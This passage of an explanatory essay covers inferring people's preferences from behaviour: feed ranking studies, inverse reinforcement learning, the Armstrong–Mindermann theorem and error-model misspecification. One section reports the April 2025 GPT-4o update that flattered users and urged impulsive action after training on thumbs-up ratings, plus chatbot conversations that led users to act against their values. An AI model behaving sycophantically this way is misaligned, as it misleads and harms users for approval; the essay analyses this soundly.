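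The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other political side. Users saw less hostility towards their own side but about the same amount towards the other side. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore favour views that people already agree with.

That outcome could partly reflect which tweets were available. Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. The researchers could also improve the feed somewhat without overriding anybody's answers. With twenty tweets and only three scores, many tweets tied, and the first version of the feed broke ties at random. When the researchers took hostility into account when breaking ties, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more content from their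 own side.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* found that young adults who arranged a news feed for an invented persona did not narrow its political range. Their feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as a feed ranked by engagement did. The paper suggests that stated preferences could naturally lead to a broader range of views.

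This is weak evidence against the Twitter result. Only 20 people took part, and they chose from 15 posts that the researchers had balanced. The researchers had also selected people whose stated and revealed preferences differed in an earlier test, excluding four who showed no gap. Those selected had engaged with low-quality news in a one-minute mock feed, but gave it at most one of the ten coins they could divide among the posts they would ideally see. Young people who say they want better news than they click on may also be unusually keen on balance.

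The two studies also asked different questions, one about individual tweets and the other about a whole feed. A Twitter user who says no to each tweet from the other side can't add that she would still like to see a few of them. Someone arranging a whole feed can include a few, and may feel that she ought to if the feed is for a stranger. A platform that wants to know how much variety people want should probably ask about the feed as a whole.

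In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users set how much weight their X feeds should give to each of Schwartz's values, then re-ranked the posts accordingly. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06, meaning that about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. In blind comparisons, people could recognise which feed followed their values, though less reliably when they had combined several. Recognising a feed is different from preferring it, since people who like the idea of a feed full of caring and independent thought might still find it dull.

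### Approval ratings and flattering chatbots

Chatbot developers also learn from what users do, including whether they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Strictly speaking, a thumbs-up is a stated preference, because the user is rating the answer. But she gives that rating with a single click right after reading, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a click on a post.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, the developer scores the model's answers using several reward signals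 and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user says he is going to quit his job to sell candles. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even though the user and his opinions are the same.

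OpenAI's explanation does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its account of the causes an "early assessment".

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. Users' immediate approval had helped both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready, so a fault that users liked in the moment could get through both stages. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused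 too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Ideally, researchers would test whether immediate approval is misleading by comparing people's ratings of conversations with how they feel about the same conversations later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some of this evidence. They used Claude models to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. The conversations took place on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. In one pattern, users asked the chatbot what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word.

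In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In some conversations, users came back with regrets, writing things like "it wasn't me" after sending messages that the chatbot had drafted. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%).

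The high ratings and the regrets come from different sets of conversations, so they do not show that the same people approved at first and had regrets later. The risk ratings are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a conversation as moderate when a person considered it mild. The number of regrets is probably too low, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't go back to the conversation to say so.

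Sharma and colleagues think the high ratings may show a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but they allow that people may have a robust desire to defer to a chatbot. Asking the same users a month later about the conversations they rated would help distinguish these explanations. Some who had let Claude write their messages might wish they had written their own, and others might be grateful that they didn't have to.

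## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from their mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and where they make mistakes, however much of it a system observes. Engineers who build a system that learns from likes and angry replies therefore cannot avoid choosing an error model by having the system learn one from that same behaviour.

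### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour because it carries over to new situations. For example, a car that has learned how a driver trades speed against comfort can apply this on a road she has never driven. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the method's success in predicting people's movements and in guiding self-driving vehicles through unfamiliar environments.

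To get from behaviour to rewards, the system has to assume something about how well people pursue what they want. The simplest assumption is that they always act optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. If she has two possible actions, worth 2 and 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time.

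This formula allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality can't tell which. If the system instead assumes that the student gives too much weight to immediate pleasures, it may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

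### Five explanations of one person

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. R is her reward function, and p is her error model, which they call a "planner". The error model takes a reward function and returns behaviour, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. If her actual behaviour is π, a pair (p, R) explains it when

p(R) = π

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some error model makes this equation true. Their proof uses an error model p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so her behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

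Suppose a woman eats potato crisps whenever the bowl is within reach, but never fetches any from the cupboard. The table gives five explanations for this, with the reward she gets for each action under each explanation. The first three follow constructions in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, and the last two are invented.

| Explanation | Eats from the bowl (what she does) | Leaves the bowl alone | Fetches crisps from the cupboard | Leaves them in the cupboard (what she does) | How she chooses |
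|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Wants the opposite | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Acts the same way whatever the rewards |
| Wants fewer crisps | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward, except that she eats whatever is within reach |
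| Wants more crisps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward, except that she forgets about food she can't see |

All five predict the same behaviour, but what her host should do depends on which is true. If she wants exactly what she does, he should leave her alone. If she wants the opposite of what she does, he should stop her when she reaches for the bowl and urge her to eat crisps when they are in the cupboard. If she has no preferences, it doesn't matter what he does. If she wants to eat fewer crisps, he should clear the bowl away, and if she wants to eat more, he should keep it full.

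Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs "degenerate". The idea that she wants exactly what she does is the revealed-preference assumption taken to its limit, and few people would believe the other two. But throwing out the degenerate pairs would not solve the host's problem, because two of the guest's friends could easily disagree about whether she wants more crisps or fewer.

### Why more observations don't help

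The host could run a test by putting the bowl across the room, where she can see it but not reach it. If she walks over and eats, "wants fewer crisps" seems to fail, because its error model covers only food within reach. But someone who favours that explanation can extend the error model to cover any crisps she can see. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that such a repair is always available. In their proof, the learner already has a full description of what she would do in every situation, including ones that have never come up, so further observation can't add any information.

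Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious than uncertainty about a person's mistakes, which can persist even if we observe her in every environment. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of her rewards, but this does no harm because doubling every reward leaves her ranking of the options unchanged. Several reward functions may also explain what an optimal person does in one environment, but observing her in enough different environments can narrow them down.

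Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the same result. For two explanations, "fewer" and "more":

P(fewer | data) / P(more | data) = [P(fewer) / P(more)] × [P(data | fewer) / P(data | more)]

If both explanations predict the same behaviour, the last ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same even after a million evenings of observation.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by Armstrong, compares this problem with choosing between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could favour either, and physicists don't need to choose. With preferences the choice matters, because an AI acts on the ones it infers. A commenter on the post describes one AI that concludes a person drinks coffee by mistake, and another that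 concludes she avoids heroin by mistake, because she would act as if she wanted it once she had tried it.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that applies to any archive of past behaviour. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive but have different right actions. A procedure that uses only the archive has the same chance of choosing each action in both worlds. Its chances of choosing the right action in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

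### How badly a system could do

Armstrong and Mindermann also quantify the possible damage as regret, which is the reward the best possible policy would have received minus the reward the system's policy receives. The result comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied systems that observe their rewards through a channel that may distort them in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to people by treating a person's behaviour as the distorted signal.

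The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the reverse of R is 1 − R. A policy that earns a total of G under R over t steps earns t − G under the reverse. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R, then:

Regret under R = M − G

Regret under the reverse = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. If we choose R to make M − m as large as possible, then M − m is the worst regret any policy could have. Every policy, however cautious, therefore risks at least half the worst possible regret.

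For example, suppose the host must decide on each of ten evenings whether to fill the bowl. A full bowl is worth 1 if the guest wants crisps and 0 if she doesn't, and an empty bowl is worth the reverse. If he fills it on seven evenings, his regret is 3 if she wants crisps and 7 if she doesn't. If he fills it on five, his regret is 5 either way, and no plan can guarantee a lower regret. If he settles on the wrong explanation and follows it every evening, his regret is 10.

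This is a worst-case result and does not mean that the two reward functions are equally likely. A host who is 95% sure that she wants crisps can fill the bowl every evening with an expected regret of only 0.5. But his 95% confidence has to come from something other than her behaviour, because both explanations fit her behaviour equally well.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer saw little novelty in this bound and thought the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

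### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists usually reject the angels, and theories that need constant repair, because simpler theories do just as well. A learner could apply the same principle, Occam's razor, to people. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair (p, R) is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the simplest pairs include bad ones.

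In the simplest pair that explains the guest's behaviour, applying the error model to the reward function produces that behaviour, π. A little more code turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. For "wants exactly what she does", the extra code gives a reward of 1 to actions that match π and 0 to all others, then adds an error model that picks the action with the highest reward. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.

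Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages that can express the extra operations briefly. They call a language "c-reasonable" if those operations never add more than c to a pair's complexity, and "reasonable" if c seems low enough. The second definition relies on intuition, and how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. A contrived language could encode the sensible explanation as a single "0" and require an enormous program for every other pair. The proof is sound, but the result is semi-formal because it depends on a condition that nobody has fully defined.

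The argument about reversed wants has the same status. For any error model p, define −p as the error model that does with R what p would do with −R. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes very little code. The explanation that she wants fewer crisps therefore has a rival of almost the same length, in which she wants more crisps but an error model reverses her wants before she acts. Even a small difference in length can matter, because in a common version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. This would favour the sensible explanation if it were shorter, but the proof doesn't establish which is shorter, and the answer may depend on the language they are written in.

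Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one, and they support this with qualitative arguments. A sensible error model has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete error model would have to include such details, and it would also depend on who was judging, because people disagree about what is rational. After thousands of years of thinking about rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes.

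These arguments make it plausible that a sensible explanation is complex, but they don't show that anything simpler would produce the same behaviour. A person's behaviour comes from a complicated brain, and the shortest program that reproduces it may be long. That program might represent wants and mistakes much as we do. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complex than the sensible pair, because the shortest way to build them would be to start from the sensible one. The NIPS reviewer wanted more rigorous support for this step in the submitted version, and pointed out that being "among the simplest" means little if the constant is large. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' reply.

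Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that taking a program's running time into account leaves "wants nothing" about as simple as before. Another proposal, requiring the reward function and the error model to be about equally complex, would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but not a program that divides the guest's life into two sets of situations and uses "wants nothing" for one and "wants exactly what she does" for the other.

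Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observations cannot settle what counts as a value or a mistake, so a learner needs assumptions about this, called **normative assumptions**. One example is the assumption that eating crisps just because they are within reach is a mistake. They see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without some further premise.

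### Can other evidence replace the assumption?

People often agree about when someone is making a mistake. For example, nobody who sees a man looking for the glasses on top of his head concludes that he enjoys searching. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about such cases must share normative assumptions. Their agreement doesn't remove the need for those assumptions, but it does help engineers who serve a whole town, because an assumption that nearly every resident accepts is easier to defend than one the engineers made up.

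People agree less about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 experiment, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles similar to the earlier $30 and $40 lotteries. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. Residents who agree about the man and his glasses may well disagree about whether a neighbour who reads angry political posts for an hour is keeping informed or can't stop.

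Evidence about the brain could reveal more than behaviour alone, because two people can behave identically for different reasons. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so she will win the money if her hand is better. Opposite wants could explain her call. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

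If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The code distinguishes the two motives, but only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would have to work out what each part represents.

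Brain evidence can still rule out some explanations. If a scan showed that the crisp-eater weighs up the taste before each handful, that would count against the "wants nothing" explanation. But suppose researchers found one process that makes her reach for the bowl and another that makes her regret it, similar to the impulsive and reflective selves in the social media model described earlier. The scan would not show which process to treat as what she wants. We could define "want" as whatever the second process produces, but that would itself be a normative assumption.

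Evidence about how a habit developed has the same limits. Learning that she started eating crisps during a stressful year would help explain the habit, but people also pick up lasting tastes in stressful years. Some researchers look further back and treat biases as shortcuts that were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

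The guest could also say that she wants to eat fewer crisps. But talking is behaviour too, so the theory that she wants exactly what she does can explain her statement by supposing that she wants to say it. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) extends the point to psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. A system could predict that a psychologist will call something a bias without treating that as evidence about biases, just as we can predict what a dishonest politician will say without believing it.

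Her statement becomes evidence about what she wants once the system assumes that people usually mean what they say. This is also a normative assumption, though nearly everyone shares it. It is only roughly true, since people sometimes exaggerate, for example about what they would pay for a cleaner river. Armstrong considers how much a system could learn from a few such assumptions. In his optimistic scenario, a system learns enough from a handful of labelled examples of preferences and biases to understand everything else people have written on the subject. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases don't fall into clear groups. For instance, he thinks the tendency to let an irrelevant number affect a price is closer to a taste than to racial bias. A system could then learn the labelled examples perfectly and still misclassify new cases. Armstrong does not settle which scenario is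 closer to the truth.

### What remains possible in practice

The theorem allows every conceivable error model, including one in which a person always acts against what they want. A system that assumes people are reasonably good at getting what they want can ignore most of these models, and may then learn a lot from its data. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough. Shah and colleagues tested assumptions of this kind on simulated people, with mixed results.

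Mistakes can even make it easier to infer what people want, if the system knows what kind of mistakes they make. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to move near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from her path which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which one she prefers.

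Predicting behaviour doesn't require a normative assumption. All five explanations of the crisp-eater's behaviour lead to the same predictions, and a self-driving car can predict that a pedestrian will step into the road without knowing whether he is making a mistake. A town can also predict which posts its residents will click on. But thirty residents click most on angry posts and rank those posts last in a survey. The town can't decide whether to show these residents more angry posts or fewer without assuming something about why they click.

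## Which assumptions let a system infer values anyway?

Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes, so every method that infers values from behaviour adds an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. Some methods assume only that people usually pick what they like, while others include a detailed model of how, for example, a hungry person gives in to a donut. The town could use any of these methods to learn something about the thirty residents who click most on angry posts but rank them last, though the methods would not all lead to the same conclusion.

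### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, another name for the Boltzmann rationality described earlier, in which people's errors are random. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this version of the formula:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum covers every option c′ that the person had, and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at β = 3 she picks the better of two options 95% of the time if its reward is 1 higher. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the average reward of her choices is within some distance of the best option's, and as little else as possible.

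To infer a preference, a system solves the formula for value. If a resident choosing between an angry post and a local report opens the angry post 70% of the time, the formula implies that the angry post is worth ln(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 0.85/β, more to her. This difference is positive for every β above zero, so the system infers that she prefers angry posts however unreliable it assumes she is.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a system that assumes noisy rationality will correctly identify a person's best actions exactly when, in every situation, she takes a best action more often than any inferior one. Her errors need not otherwise follow the formula. A system that assumes people always choose optimally has no such tolerance for error.

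The assumption of noisy rationality fails when a person's most frequent action is a mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that a model can predict very well the behaviour of a daily smoker who wishes to quit and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

In simulations for *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming that the simulated people were noisily rational distorted the inferred rewards much more than their biases did. One of these people could see only a few steps ahead, so she headed for a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. The system inferred that the distant reward could not be worth much more.

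People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a system that assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero as she learns. In general, this system can find her preferred action in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. If it assumes noisy rationality instead, it can estimate her whole reward function, and its accuracy depends on how often she has been in each situation. But a perfectly noisy-rational person would already have to know the exact value of every action, which is a strange assumption about someone who is still learning.

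### Models of particular biases

Evans and colleagues modeled people as making specific mistakes instead of random errors. One is false belief, such as thinking that a closed shop is open. Another is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 she changes her mind and takes the $100.

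The researchers distinguish people who foresee such reversals from those who don't. In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up there instead. Beth has similar tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café.

The system starts with a range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, random error and foresight. It calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed walks, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each person. In one test it was given three walks by the same person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café after a detour like Beth's. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The model with temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour makes little sense for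 someone who would rather have a donut.

When 50 people judged the same walks, 54% also thought the walker preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven points, this is hard to distinguish from an even split. The walker was imaginary, so there was no real preference to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard than human judgement should be a priority.

Their method can find only the biases that someone has programmed into it. The program also contains a normative assumption, that a person's real preferences are her tastes before discounting. It therefore counts the pull of a nearby donut as temptation and never as part of what she values.

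*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate preferences from decision errors, even when researchers choose the preferences themselves. The researchers instructed language models to adopt personas with particular priorities and then observed their choices. Estimating the preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than fixing the preferences at their intended values. This improvement could mean that the models' preferences differed from the intended ones, or that the researchers' assumptions about how the models make choices were wrong.

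### Statements, corrections and choices as evidence about one reward function

Jeon and colleagues extend noisy rationality to almost anything a person does in response to a machine. The designer works out what options the person had and what the machine would do in response to each. The formula then treats her action as a choice between those results. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it alone, so she probably preferred that it stay still rather than do whatever it was about to do.

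The same method works for instructions. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can infer, by considering what else she could have said, that she wants it to go somewhere by a dry route.

To combine several pieces of evidence, the system multiplies their probabilities:

P(all the evidence | r) = P(first piece | r) × P(second piece | r) × …

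Each kind of evidence can have its own β, so a system can give more weight to careful statements than to hurried clicks. Multiplying their likelihoods is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know r.

In an invented example, a system starts by giving equal probability to the hypotheses that a resident prefers reporting and that she prefers angry posts. When asked, she says she prefers reporting. The system assumes that people who prefer reporting say so with probability 0.8, and that people who prefer angry posts claim to prefer reporting with probability 0.4, because some of them want to look good. The resident then clicks on angry posts 7 times out of 10.

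Suppose the chance of an angry click is 0.3 for someone who prefers reporting and 0.7 for someone who prefers angry posts. The odds in favour of reporting are then:

(0.8/0.4) × (0.3/0.7)⁷ × (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 0.067

This gives "prefers reporting" a probability of about 6%. But perhaps impulse leads even people who prefer reporting to click on angry posts with probability 0.65. The odds become:

(0.8/0.4) × (0.65/0.7)⁷ × (0.35/0.3)³ ≈ 1.89

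Now the probability is about 65%. Her statement and her clicks are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the error model.

The town can't estimate the 0.3 or the 0.65 from its click records, because it would first have to know which residents prefer reporting. It could get an estimate from the clicks of residents who chose reporting after a long discussion with their neighbours, but only by assuming that what people say after discussion is what they want.

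The results also depend on the assumption about her statement. If people who prefer angry posts were also 80% likely to say "reporting", the system could learn nothing from her answer, and the two results would drop to about 3% and 49%.

Clicks are also rarely independent, since reading one angry post can make a reader more likely to click on another. If her ten clicks contained only as much information as five independent ones, the first result would rise from 6% to about 27%. A system that treats clicks as independent will be too confident, and will usually give them too much weight compared with statements because it has so many of them.

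Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may be wrong about which options a person had. If the feed showed this resident only seven angry posts and three local reports, and she opened all ten, the designer could learn from her clicks what the feed contained but nothing about her preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that such errors can be catastrophic.

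The method also assumes that a single reward function explains everything the person says and does. A resident might want reporting when she thinks as a voter and angry posts when she wants entertainment. If she really wants both, at different times, a system that only tries to infer which she prefers will get a misleading answer even with a perfect error model.

### Return visits instead of clicks

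A system can also use the behaviour that people are most likely to have thought about. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, impulse keeps a session going, but only the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A platform could therefore give more weight to whether people come back than to what they click on.

A small extension of that model shows what return visits could add. The original model fixes the value of the user's time elsewhere at 1 per post. If we call it w and let it vary from day to day, her expected utility from a visit becomes:

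v/(1 − q) − w × (average session length)

As before, v is the value of a post to the reflective self and q is the chance that she still wants more after each one. The two users compared earlier both have v = 4 and sessions that average six posts. The first has q = 0.8 and rarely scrolls on impulse, while the second has q = 0.5 and often does. A visit is worth 20 − 6w to the first and 8 − 6w to the second. On a quiet day, when w = 1, both visit. On a busy day, when w = 2, a visit is worth 8 to the first and −4 to the second, so only the first visits. The platform can therefore tell them apart by when they visit, even though their sessions look identical.

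Visits made out of habit would make this difference harder to detect. A resident may also return to a feed she dislikes because the council announces road closures there. Another may find what she needs in two minutes and have no reason to come back that week.

A visit also reflects a resident's judgement of the whole feed, so it does not show which posts made the feed worth opening. To find out, the town could give randomly chosen residents more reporting for a month and compare how often they and other residents return. This would be slow, and it would show the effect on the group more clearly than what any one resident wants.

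### Motives from activity logs

Language models can be used to infer motives without listing biases in advance. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded people's computer screens for at least four days. One language model described what each person was doing. Another looked for observations that recurred or seemed to conflict and suggested a motive behind them, first within each day and then across days. The same observation could support several motives. For example, someone who takes on a lot of administrative work may have trouble saying no, or may be using it to put off something harder.

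Nine people rated the resulting insights alongside the output of an earlier system that mostly reported facts about them. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the insights 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's output. For accuracy, they gave the insights 1.30 and the earlier system's output 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the researchers conclude that the insights were no less accurate. But a study of nine people could easily have missed a real difference.

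People's agreement with an insight is also an imperfect test of whether it is true, since people often recognise themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone. A good check would be to have participants rate some insights that, without their knowledge, were based on another person's screen.

In a second study, an AI agent proposed ways to help 12 other people with their tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well the proposals addressed their underlying needs. Proposals based on the insights averaged 4.60, compared with 3.84 for those based only on information about the task. Both types scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is better evidence that the insights are useful, though it covers only 140 proposals.

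Some of the mistakes came from the short recording period. One participant said the system's insights about her were skewed because it had observed her only during spring break. Another mistake was about a man's values. The system detected that his cooking with friends competed with his research, and treated this as a problem. He wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" He agreed that the two competed, but not that this was bad for him.

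Here the error model is whatever the language model learned about people during training, together with its instructions. Those instructions were to look for behaviours in tension, and unsurprisingly it found some. Anyone can object to the assumptions that Evans and colleagues wrote down, but the unwritten assumption that research matters more than cooking came to light because the man saw the result.

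### How much do small errors in the error model matter?

No error model will be exactly right, so engineers need to know whether a nearly right one is good enough. More data can make small errors matter more. Suppose the invented resident goes on to make 1,000 clicks, 700 of them on angry posts. If the model assumes that each click by someone who prefers reporting has a 0.65 chance of being on an angry post, the probability that she prefers reporting falls below 1%. If it assumes a chance of 0.70, the clicks don't change the probability, which stays at the 67% given by her statement alone. After ten clicks, the same five-point difference changed the result only from 65% to 67%.

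Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) present a pessimistic and an optimistic result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic result is that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if a person's behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model. To show this, they had to construct a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice.

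The optimistic result puts a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that a person's choices respond smoothly to her rewards. For instance, if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. When the condition holds, a better model of behaviour gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found simple cases where the condition fails, but also many natural biases that satisfy it.

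They then tested this with simulated people and with ten real ones, who played a game where they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, which could mislead a learner that assumed expert play. As the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the learner's model, its estimate steadily improved.

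These results are encouraging, but the task was easy in two ways. The learner had to infer a single number, whereas a person's values have many parts that it could get wrong. The researchers also improved the model by moving it directly towards the players' real behaviour. Engineers who don't know the real behaviour may fix one error and introduce another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. They prove that a learner that is wrong by any amount about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the environment, cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large. Being wrong about β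 does no harm, because β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

Even a tiny error in the discount rate could matter a lot. Suppose a learner thinks that a resident values a reward one step later at 98% of its worth, when the true figure is 99%. It could infer that she gains 980 points when she opens the feed and loses 1,000 one step later when she closes it. At 98%, the later loss is worth 980 and cancels the gain. These rewards therefore don't change her predicted behaviour, and the learner cannot rule them out from the data. At her true rate, the later loss is worth 990, so each visit loses 10 points. If she really prefers reporting to angry posts by 1 point, that loss outweighs her preference, and a system that plans for her using this reward function could keep her away from the feed altogether.

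Few engineers would accept a reward function with a pointless bonus of 980, and they could rule it out by allowing reward functions to score only the three kinds of post. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward function is still allowed. A town that uses this restriction will miss the values of a resident who mainly cares about who else sees the posts.

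Skalse and Abate also prove that very small errors in the predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, someone who is almost indifferent between reporting and angry posts might choose reporting 51% of the time when she slightly prefers it and 49% when she slightly prefers angry posts, so a two-point error can reverse the inferred preference. Their scale doesn't measure how strong her preference is, so this error counts as a complete reversal. But if she hardly cares which she gets, the mistake does her very little harm.

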